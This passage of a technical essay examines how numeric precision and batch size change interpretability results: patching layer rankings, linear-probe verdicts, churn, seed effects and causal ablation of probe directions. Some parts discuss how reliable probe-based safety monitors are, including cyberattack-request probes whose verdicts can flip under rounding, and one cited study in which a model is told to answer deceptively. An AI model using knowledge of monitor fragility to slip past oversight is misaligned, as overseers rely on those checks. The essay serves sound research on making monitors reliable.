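The table also shows that switching from fp32 to bf16 lowered layer 14's lead by 0.04 to 0.06 on every seed. This shift is much easier to measure than the lead itself because both formats use the same prompts, so most of the variation between prompts cancels out.

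More prompts would not make the formats agree if the averages stayed the same. With about 3,000 pairs, the interval for the difference between the layers would exclude zero in each format, with layer 14 ahead in fp32 and layer 17 ahead in bf16. The bf16 result might still apply only to one batch size, because a change of 0.02 in each layer could reverse a lead of 0.02.

A band makes the ranking more stable but loses some detail. Pazienza tested a similar rule, under which the top two AlphaFold 3 candidates counted as tied if their scores were within 0.001 of each other. The rate at which the top candidate changed between platforms fell to 3–6%, but about 54% of predictions counted as ties.

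Pazienza also found that using more seeds made the top candidate less stable. The older TPU and the L4 chose different top candidates 26.4% of the time with one seed and 48.3% with twenty, probably because each seed adds five candidates and near-ties become more likely. Adding prompts to a layer study does not have this effect, because it improves the measurements of a fixed list of layers. Ranking 384 heads instead of 24 layers might have it, because there are more candidates.

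### Which precision should be the reference?

For claims about what a set of weights computes, fp32 is the better reference because its results depend much less on kernels and batch size. In Pythia-70M, the extreme case from Salishev and colleagues, a patching sweep on the bf16 logits would give most layers an effect of exactly zero and a few an effect of 8 or more.

If the claim is about a deployed system that runs in bf16, the fp32 model differs slightly from it, and the fp32 ranking may not explain an answer that appears only in bf16. The researcher should then use the same kernels and software as the deployed system. The computation can still vary, since batch sizes often change with traffic. By default, PyTorch also lets some GPUs round partial sums to bf16, which can change the result. It would be better to run several realistic configurations and report how often each layer ranks first.

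For most interpretability papers, a reasonable default is to rank the layers in fp32 and then check the leading ones in bf16. If the results disagree, as in the worked example, the paper should report both. A researcher can test whether fp32 is accurate enough by repeating a few prompts in 64-bit arithmetic or by adding small artificial errors to the fp32 run, as Lee did for gradients.

Agreement between formats shows that a result is reproducible but not that the causal account is correct. With an fp32 trunk and the highest matrix precision, Pazienza's five accelerators produced the same top candidate in at least 98% of predictions. Accuracy was 70.7% on all five, compared with 70.0% to 71.0% in bf16. But in a layer study, a hook that cuts off part of the gradient would give similar wrong rankings in both formats.

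### What a consensus can and cannot detect

Instead of measuring how much a result varies, a researcher can keep only the parts that never change. Parekh's CIRCUS does this for circuits. It starts from one attribution graph, whose nodes are features inside the model and whose edges carry estimated direct effects. It then prunes the graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge a stability score:

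$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain edge } e}{\text{number of pruned graphs}}$$

The consensus circuit contains only the edges with a score of 1.

Parekh includes threshold combinations that keep few nodes but many edges, and others that keep many nodes but few edges. This is because if every combination were simply stricter than the last, the edges that survived all of them would just be those that survived the strictest one.

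With nine combinations, the consensus retained about 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B, although it was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. In Parekh's conference abstract, the consensus retained 86% of the edge weight and was 28 times smaller. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the consensus nodes had 57% of the effect of patching every node in the union, compared with 20% for a random set of the same size.

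These results suggest that the consensus finds parts of the model that matter. But the correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29, so whether an edge survives every threshold is a poor guide to its importance.

CIRCUS also cannot detect an error in the original graph. All the pruned versions come from one attribution run, so if bf16 rounding or a faulty hook has inflated an edge's weight, that edge may pass every threshold. An edge that is strong only on the chosen prompt may also pass them all.

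*Certified Circuits* (2026) varies the data instead. It repeats the circuit search on 1,000 subsamples and leaves out neurons whose inclusion is inconsistent across the resulting circuits. This can remove neurons that depend on a few examples, but it would still keep a neuron that was included in every subsample because of rounding. A consensus ranking of layers would have the same weakness unless its runs also differed in precision and batch size.

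## Do probes give the same answer at every precision?

Probes almost always give the same answer at every precision, provided that the model processes the same text in each run. A linear probe's answer depends only on which side of a boundary the hidden state falls, and most hidden states lie much further from that boundary than rounding moves them. Rounding can reverse a layer ranking, however, because the ranking may depend on tiny differences between patched runs.

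### When a small change alters a verdict

A linear probe learns from hidden states with known labels, such as states from the ends of positive and negative film reviews. For each hidden state $h$, it computes a score and converts it to a probability:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to give the correct labels higher probabilities. The probe classifies a hidden state as "positive" if $s$ is above zero. The boundary is the flat surface where $s = 0$, and a hidden state's distance from it is $|s|/\lVert w \rVert$.

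If rounding changes $h$ to $h + \delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The verdict changes only if this shift has the opposite sign to $s$ and is larger:

$$|w \cdot \delta| > |s|$$

Since $|w \cdot \delta|$ cannot exceed $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, the verdict is safe whenever $\delta$ is shorter than the distance to the boundary. A longer $\delta$ may still be harmless, depending on its direction. Here is an invented probe with two weights, $w = (3, 4)$, and a hidden state with a score of 0.8, which puts it 0.16 from the boundary:

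| Change $\delta$ | Length of $\delta$ | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.10 | 0.30 | Same |
| (−0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 | 0.80 | Same |
| (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.20 | −0.20 | Changes |

The longest change has no effect because it runs parallel to the boundary.

A safety monitor may use a threshold other than zero. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and chose each threshold mainly to avoid false alarms. The same condition applies, but with distance measured from the chosen threshold instead of from zero.

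The probe's weights also have to be on the same scale as the hidden states. Many researchers first standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Jiang notes that weights learned this way have to be divided by those standard deviations before being applied to the raw states. Dividing by a small standard deviation can make a probe very sensitive to a coordinate that is large but nearly constant. If a coordinate averages 50 with a standard deviation of 0.1, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.25 apart, or 2.5 standard deviations.

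### The experiment

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Alizishaan Khatri measured how often such changes happen in practice:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B |
| Tasks | Positive or negative film review; spam or ordinary text message |
| Batch sizes | 4, 8, 16 |
| Number formats | fp32, bf16, fp16 |
| Depths | After block 3, and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the layers |
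| Token positions | Last prompt token; generated tokens 5, 10 and 20 |
| Probes | Logistic regression; neural networks with one or three hidden layers |

Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 in one format, then tested it without retraining in the other configurations. There was one probe for every combination of model, task, depth, position, probe type and format, for a total of 864. Khatri then excluded Gemma in fp16, which left 768.

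In bf16, changing only the batch size moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt by a median of 1.3% of its length in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. The changes in Llama and Qwen were about eight times as large as in fp16, which is expected because fp16 has three more fraction bits. The noise grew little with depth and was typically 1.6 times as large in the deeper blocks as in block 3.

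For Gemma, two bf16 runs with different batch sizes differed slightly more (0.49%) than a bf16 run and an fp32 run (0.44%). If the errors in the two bf16 runs were independent and equally large, the runs would differ from each other about 1.4 times as much as either differs from fp32. The ratio was 1.1, which suggests that the two batch sizes share some of their error. Khatri describes each batch size as an independent draw of rounding noise, but comparing batch sizes would not reveal an error they share.

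Rounding noise tended to be largest in the directions in which the hidden states varied most between texts (rank correlation 0.88), so it was not confined to directions that probes ignore. The verdicts therefore more likely stayed stable because the hidden states were far from the boundary than because the noise happened to fall in a harmless direction.

### Results at the end of the prompt

Accuracy stayed the same in 74% of the 1,392 comparisons at the last prompt token. The largest change was 0.47 percentage points, a net difference of five reviews in a test set of 1,066. Gains and losses were about equally common.

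Khatri also counted individual verdicts, but only for probes trained on fp32 states from the final layer. At the prompt, 0.076% of those verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. This average includes fp32 comparisons in which nothing changed, so the rates involving bf16 are higher:

| What changed between the runs | Probe verdicts changed at the prompt | First generated token changed |
|---|---|---|
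| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.018% | 0.36% |
| fp32 to fp16 | 0.012% | 0.36% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.143% | 2.05% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.117% | 2.57% |
| bf16 to fp16 | 0.102% | 2.85% |

Moving from fp32 to bf16 changed slightly fewer verdicts than changing the batch size in bf16. If the error that bf16 runs share were harmful, the move to bf16 should have changed more.

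The number of verdicts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The prompt figure is based on 488,070 pairs of verdicts, but these come from only 1,870 test texts, which Khatri reused across models, probe types and pairs of runs. The same few borderline texts may account for many of the changes. In fp32, changing the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts across all four positions. For Llama and Qwen at the prompt, this was practically guaranteed because nearly all the hidden states were bit-for-bit identical.

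### Why the model's own choice changes more often

On the same prompts, changing the batch size in bf16 altered 0.14% of the probes' classifications and 2.1% of the model's next-token choices. Khatri attributes the difference to margin. Training a probe pushes its two classes away from the decision boundary, but a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied.

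Near-ties also accounted for most of the token changes that Wu and Xu measured. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which raising the batch size from 1 to 32 in Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the top token 62 times, always in the 4.3% of steps where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

Khatri did not group the probe verdicts by distance from the boundary, so the explanation for the probes rests on indirect evidence, such as the near-perfect correlation between their scores in different runs.

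The factor of 15 is also specific to these tasks. The models received raw reviews and text messages with no question to answer, so many continuations were plausible and near-ties were probably common. The factor would be smaller for prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which usually have a clearer next token. It would also be smaller for a harder probing task, which would leave more examples near the probe's boundary.

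### What happens in generated text

After the prompt, each model generated 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely one. Probes trained on the hidden states at tokens 5, 10 and 20 still had to classify the original review or message. Khatri separated the texts on which two runs generated the same tokens from those on which they diverged:

| Position of the hidden state | All verdicts changed | Changed, same tokens | Changed, diverged tokens | Average change in accuracy |
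|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At token 20, the diverged cases made up about a fifth of the comparisons but about 96% of the changed verdicts. In most of them, the runs had probably split at an earlier near-tie, so the probe received the hidden state of a different sentence. A changed verdict there is weak evidence about the probe's sensitivity to arithmetic differences.

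The grouping explains most of the rise from 3.75% to 12.87%, rather than diverged text affecting probes more as it gets longer. A case counts as diverged if the tokens differ at any recorded position, and only 33% of the diverged cases differed by token 5. If verdicts for the rest changed at the same rate as for matching text, the rate among cases that had diverged by then was already about 11%.

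The small rate for matching tokens may also include some undetected divergence. Khatri compared the tokens at only four positions, so two runs could differ at token 7 and still count as matching. Weaker probes on later tokens may also contribute. On texts with matching tokens, probe accuracy fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at token 20, and the margins were probably smaller too.

To test how precision affects a probe's results on generated text, a researcher can generate each answer once and run the model on that same text at both precisions. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effects of rounding in the hidden states with those of changes in what the model wrote. Khatri similarly suggests that monitors re-encode generated text deterministically before applying a probe.

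### How equal accuracy can hide changed verdicts

Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 texts in fp32 and bf16. The bf16 run corrects 14 of the fp32 run's mistakes but makes 14 new ones, so the accuracy is the same although 28 verdicts have changed. For a task with two classes, let $g$ be the share of texts that go from wrong to right and $l$ the share that go from right to wrong. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l, \qquad \text{verdicts changed} = g + l$$

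Machine-learning researchers call the second quantity **churn**. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which could disagree on 1% to 19% of cases. The upper limit is the sum of their error rates, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that this bound holds in general.

Because of this bound, easy tasks are also a weak test. If a spam probe is 99% accurate in both runs, at most 2% of its predictions can change. At 86% accuracy, which is typical of the film-review probes at the prompt, up to 28% can change.

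In Khatri's experiment, the numbers of verdicts that changed in each direction were nearly equal. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts moved from the first class to the second and 6,813 moved the other way. The share of changed verdicts was about nine times the average change in accuracy at token 20 and about twice the average change at the prompt. Equal accuracy would not be enough for a monitor if one configuration raised an alarm about a user and another did not.

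### How much does the probe's training seed matter?

A probe's training seed may set its initial weights, the order of its training examples or the split between training and test data. Khatri used only one seed, and repeating the whole procedure with it reproduced every accuracy exactly. Without results from other seeds, we can't say whether a change of 0.47 points is smaller than the usual difference between two trained probes.

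Other studies suggest that it often is. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained probes with five seeds to find uncertain passages in generated text, and tested them on the same evaluation set. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.005 to 0.017. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, the standard deviation was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. Its three seeds also changed the data split, so this includes sampling variation. When the probes were tested on a different dataset, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for two models.

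Weak probes can vary much more between seeds. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested probes for sentence structure with three seeds. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy was between 97.9% and 100%. For the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, it was 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5%. Every accuracy the paper lists is a multiple of 1/48, so the test set probably had only 48 examples. If so, the two lowest Gemma results differ by six examples.

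Kramár and colleagues trained every type of probe with 100 seeds. Picking the seed that did best on validation data, instead of a median one, lowered the test error by 0.008 on average, though the median improvement was 0.003. Changing the type of probe lowered the error from 0.064 to 0.025. These errors weight false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, so they are not directly comparable with Khatri's accuracies.

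Probes with similar accuracy can also have very different weights. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes on a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles. One probe predicted whether a maze cell was near the goal with an average accuracy of 84.9%, but its weight vectors from different seeds were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06. For walls, the accuracy was 100% and the similarity was 0.79. The maze seeds also changed the training data, so the differences in weights aren't purely an effect of initialisation.

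When the weights differ this much, $w \cdot \delta$ differs too, and the same rounding error may change one probe's classification but not another's. A researcher can remove part of this variation by computing the direction directly from the data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. This requires no random initialisation, so the seed affects the direction only through the choice of examples.

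Khatri did not compare the churn between seeds with the churn between formats on the same texts. Doing so would require retraining some of the probes with several seeds, but no new runs of the language models.

### Limits of the result

The experiment covered two binary tasks, neither as hard as most safety monitoring. In the cyberattack study, the basic linear probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. Rounding is a minor concern for a probe that fails this badly, but examples near the threshold may be more common on harder tasks, which is why Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding.

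*DECK* (2026) studied a harder task with a much coarser format, training probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict whether its answers to trivia questions were correct. The probes scored only 0.70 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The final hidden states from 4-bit and fp16 versions of the model had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and final-layer probes trained separately on each version gave similar results. For vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.98 means a distance of about 20% of that length, far more than the 1% typical of bf16, although the paper calls the difference slight. Because *DECK* trained a new probe for the fp16 states, the result does not show that a probe trained in one format would give the same predictions in the other.

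Lower precision can also rearrange hidden states more thoroughly. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured the similarities between a model's representations of different emotions, once in fp16 and once in an 8-bit format. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 in Mistral 7B. The study did not test probes, and some of the change may come from differences in generated text, but these results are a reason not to assume that Khatri's result holds at 8 bits.

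The hardware also limits these results. Llama and Qwen ran on an A100 GPU in fp32 and on an L4 in the 16-bit formats, so both the GPU and the precision differed in their comparisons with fp32. All the Gemma runs used the L4. The largest accuracy change at the prompt was 0.47 points when the GPU stayed the same and 0.38 when it changed, so the effects were small in both cases. The batch sizes were also small, and production systems may use kernels that Khatri did not test.

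Gemma-3-4B failed in fp16. Some of its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest value fp16 can store, and all its logits became NaN ("not a number"), as did its hidden states at the three later depths. A probe cannot compute a score from NaN values. Bf16 avoided the problem because it has a wider range.

A linear probe should almost always give the same answer for a given prompt in bf16 and fp32 if both formats can represent the activations and most examples are far from its decision boundary. A researcher can check this for a particular probe by running it on hidden states from both formats and counting how many answers change. This takes one extra forward pass per prompt.

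## What can a stable probe establish when the layer ranking is unstable?

Suppose that patching identifies layer 14 in fp32 and layer 17 in bf16, but a probe reads the landmark's country after layer 14 with 94% accuracy in both formats and with every training seed. The researcher could drop the disputed ranking and report the probe result instead. That result stands, because changing the precision rarely changes a probe's verdicts and because it never depended on which layer has the larger effect. But it answers a different question:

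| Claim | Does the stable probe support it? |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier can read the country from the state after layer 14 | Yes, on prompts like those tested |
| A monitor that reads layer 14 will work in both formats | Yes, on similar prompts |
| The country becomes linearly readable between layers 3 and 14 | Yes, if accuracy at layer 3 is much lower |
| Layer 14 computes the country | No, because an earlier layer may have written it |
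| The model uses this information to answer | No |
| Layer 14 matters more than layer 17 | No |

Low probe accuracy does not rule out a causal role either. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) calls readability necessary for one, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a counterexample in vision transformers that count objects. In the early layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects changed the model's answer, although probes read the count poorly there. Perhaps each object token holds only part of what later layers need to compute the count. Probes read the count from a summary token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

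### Removing what the probe reads

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* tested whether the features that contribute to a probe's score also determine the next token. The researchers trained probes for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, they used transcoders, substitute networks that break the output of the MLPs into many separate features, to trace which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the logit of the next token. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the probe's trace, only in the logit's trace, or in both.

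The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Concept | Probe score, before and after removing probe-only features | Token changed, probe-only | Token changed, logit-only | Token changed, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 → 41.3 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 → −12.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 → −16.4 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 → 29.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |

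Removing the logit-only features changed the probe score by less than 1 in every case. In Llama, removing these features always changed the next token, while removing probe-only features never did. A toxicity probe could therefore be stable even if most of the features it uses have no effect on the next token.

The experiment's design partly explains the contrast between 0% and 100%. The researchers selected the logit-only features because they supported the top token, so removing them should often change it. In Gemma, the logit-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, and the experiment had no control that removed the same number of random features. The top token changes only if its margin crosses zero, so the count misses smaller effects. The model might still use the concept later in its reply.

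The samples are also small. The paper gives 50 prompts per concept, but exactly 50 prompts can't produce rates of 17%, 25% or 67%. The reasoning and truthfulness rates would all fit 12 prompts. With zero changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% for 50 prompts and about 26% for 12. The researchers' conclusion that "knowing and saying" use separable circuits fits the toxicity and sentiment results much better than the truthfulness results.

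### An early cause and a late signal

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* studied mathematics problems that a model solves when the text is clean but fails when it contains typos or similar errors. In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from the clean text and counted how many failures this fixed. They also measured the distance between the clean and corrupted hidden states at every layer, and checked at which layer it best separated the problems the model failed from those it still solved. Like a trained probe, this distance reads a signal without changing the model.

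In Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8. For most types of error, the distance hardly separated failures from successes before layer 15 and separated them best from layer 28 onwards. Even in those later layers, the two groups' averages differed by only 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most error types. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations means that a random failure has a larger distance than a random success about 64% of the time.

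These results are compatible because restoring the clean state early prevents damage in all the later layers, while the distance in the late layers reflects damage that has already built up. A probe trained to predict failure might well be most accurate near layer 30 in every format, but the failure would have started in an earlier layer.

The researchers trusted the patching results only for models that passed a check. Replacing the states at all layers at once had to fix at least 80% of the failures:

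| Model | Failures fixed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | No |
| Mistral-7B | At most 65% | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | No |

Replacing every state should in principle reproduce the clean run, so even 85% suggests a problem. Typos can change how text splits into tokens, which makes it hard to match positions between the two versions. The models also ran in bf16 and wrote long answers, so a near-tie between tokens could have made some patched runs diverge from the clean run. The study tested neither explanation.

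Qwen2.5-14B passed only narrowly. With 84 problems, the 95% interval for its result is about 76% to 91%, which includes the cut-off. A control patch of random noise fixed 20.5% of failures. Patching single layers in the first third of the model fixed 73% of failures, compared with 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last third. The best single layer was layer 23 of 48, in the middle third. For this model, the data support ranking the last third below the rest, but not a claim that the early layers matter most.

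### Choosing the best probe layer is also a ranking

When a patching ranking is unstable, ranking layers by probe accuracy instead may not single out a layer either, because many layers can be nearly tied. For example, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the main causal effect was at layer 5.

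*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scored probes with a partial correlation and found that the scores of the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in the models tested, and by 0.0006 in Mistral 7B. The study retested its leading candidates with seven new seeds before choosing one. *RAPTOR* (2026) instead chooses a layer for each seed, taking the earliest if there is a tie, so its average over seeds may combine results from different layers.

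In this invented example, a researcher tests a separate probe for each layer on the same 500 prompts, each about a different landmark:

| Layer | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 88.0% | 84.9% to 90.6% |
| 14 | 471 | 94.2% | 91.8% to 95.9% |
| 17 | 468 | 93.6% | 91.1% to 95.4% |

Because the probes share the same prompts, she should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that only the layer 14 probe is right on 12 prompts and only the layer 17 probe is right on 9. Layer 14's lead is then 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 2.4, so the data do not show which probe is better. At these rates, she would need about 4,500 prompts for the interval to exclude zero. If, compared with layer 10, only the layer 14 probe is right on 41 prompts and only the layer 10 probe is right on 10, layer 14's lead is 6.2 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 8.9,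 which excludes zero.

Rounding is a smaller problem here. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, moving from fp32 to bf16 changed fewer than one in 500 verdicts at the end of the prompt. That could reverse a lead of one prompt, but a new sample of prompts is more likely than a new number format to reverse a lead of three.

As with patching, the top layer's score tends to be too high unless the researcher measures it on new prompts. If the probes at ten layers all have a true accuracy of 94% and their errors are independent, the highest score on a 500-prompt test will be about 1.6 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller when the probes fail on the same prompts.

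In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak accuracy by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer that had appeared to beat the output no longer did. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a smaller effect in the language models it tested, with average inflation ranging from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks. Even so, 0.019 is about three times layer 14's lead over layer 17 in the example.

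A range of layers may be more reproducible than a single best layer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for a truth probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* selects the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most steeply, within a range of layers whose accuracy is close to the peak. It uses this rule rather than simply choosing the most accurate layer because a layer can have high accuracy merely by carrying forward information from earlier layers. The rule is a better guide to where the model forms the representation, but it still relies on ranking layers. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was nearly flat across layers, and the rule selected layer 1, where the probe was only 55.2% accurate.

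### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. It might learn that "Eiffel" means France and "Colosseum" means Italy without reading anything about countries from the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build it in two steps, which for the landmark probe would be:

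1. Give each landmark a random label, France or Italy.
2. Use that label in every prompt that mentions the landmark, and train a new probe on the relabelled data.

The new labels have no connection with geography, so the probe can learn them only by memorising each landmark's label. **Selectivity** is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. If the real probe scores 94%, memorisation could explain most of that result when the control probe scores 90%, but much less when the control probe scores 55%. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

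Controls can also test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a reasoning chain would help a model answer correctly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by reading a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

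Low selectivity can come from the hidden states rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method itself learned little. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. Random word labels are easier to learn from hidden states that clearly identify each word, whatever probe the researcher uses.

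Held-out data is a more direct guard against memorisation, if the researcher holds out whole landmarks. A probe that had memorised the name "Eiffel Tower" would still score well on new prompts about it. But holding out landmarks does not remove a shortcut that is present throughout the dataset. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, one of the most informative features for truthfulness responded to place names, probably because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country. Testing the probe on false statements about other subjects would show how much it relies on place names.

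### Testing whether the model uses the direction

A defender of probes can reply that researchers can also intervene along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions that a probe had found and measured the change in the model's performance.

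Let $\hat w$ be the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output margin with respect to the hidden state $h$. Removing the direction and estimating the effect on the margin gives

$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w, \qquad \Delta y \approx -(\hat w \cdot h)(\hat w \cdot g)$$

The probe measures the first factor, $\hat w \cdot h$. The second factor is how strongly the margin responds to the first. A probe's accuracy gives no information about the second factor, which may be zero.

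In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing the probe's direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction affects the output.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to study smaller parts of the state:

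| Features removed (16 each) | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that changed the probe's reading more had less effect on the model's answers. A researcher therefore needs more than the probe's weights to tell which features the model uses.

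In one test on 800 statements, removing features of the second kind turned 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers into "False", but only 4 of its 90 "False" answers into "True". The features therefore make the model more likely to answer "True", but this does not show that the model uses them to determine whether a statement is true.

Similarly accurate probes can also lead to different interventions. Tiwari and colleagues varied how strongly regularisation limited the weights of a logistic regression probe. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but at the strongest setting, the overlap between the probe's 30 highest-weighted features and those of the unregularised probe fell to 0.07. They therefore used a direction that does not depend on such a setting. A researcher who uses logistic regression should repeat the intervention with probes trained at several regularisation strengths.

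The result of this kind of test also depends on margin size, because the test counts only changed answers. If removing a direction lowers every margin by 0.3, it will change many answers where most margins are below 0.3 and none where all margins are above 1. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the shared features changed 24% of answers about Spanish translations but none about classes of animals. They suggest that the animal statements had larger margins.

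The experiment ran in bf16, but rounding is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 18.1% against less than 1% for random features. Rounding could matter if someone used the same test to rank layers. Suppose that removing the direction changes 18.1% of answers at layer 14 and 17.8% at layer 17. On 600 statements, the difference is about two answers, which rounding could produce if a few margins are close to zero. Measuring the average change in the margin in fp32 avoids counting each answer as either changed or unchanged, but the researcher would still need to run the earlier checks on the gap between the two layers.

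### Rewriting a claim to match its evidence

Suppose a researcher's draft paper contains the sentence "Layer 14 is where the model retrieves the country of a landmark." Her probe results are the invented ones above, and they hold in both formats and for five training seeds. She chose the layers on separate data, and none of the test landmarks appeared in training. Her patching results are those of the earlier worked example, in which layers 14 and 17 were both far ahead of layer 10 but too close to each other to rank. She also removed the probe's direction after layer 14, which lowered the Paris–Rome margin by an average of 0.40 in fp32 and 0.38 in bf16, compared with 0.02 for random directions in both formats.

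| Part of the draft claim | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Layer 14" | Neither the probes nor patching can separate it from layer 17 | "Layers 14 and 17" |
| "is where" | She followed up only three layers, and earlier layers may have written the information | "after" |
| "the model retrieves" | A probe shows only that the information is readable | "a linear probe can read" |
| "of a landmark" | She tested only French and Italian landmarks | "of French and Italian landmarks" |

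The intervention justifies a separate claim about use, so the revised passage could be:

A linear probe can tell French landmarks from Italian ones using the hidden states after layers 14 and 17, with about 94% accuracy on new landmarks in both bf16 and fp32. Patching either layer has a larger effect on the answer than patching layer 10, but we cannot tell which of the two has the larger effect. Removing the probe's direction after layer 14 lowers the margin by about 0.4 logits, so the model's answer depends partly on information along that direction. We have not identified the layer that first computes the country.
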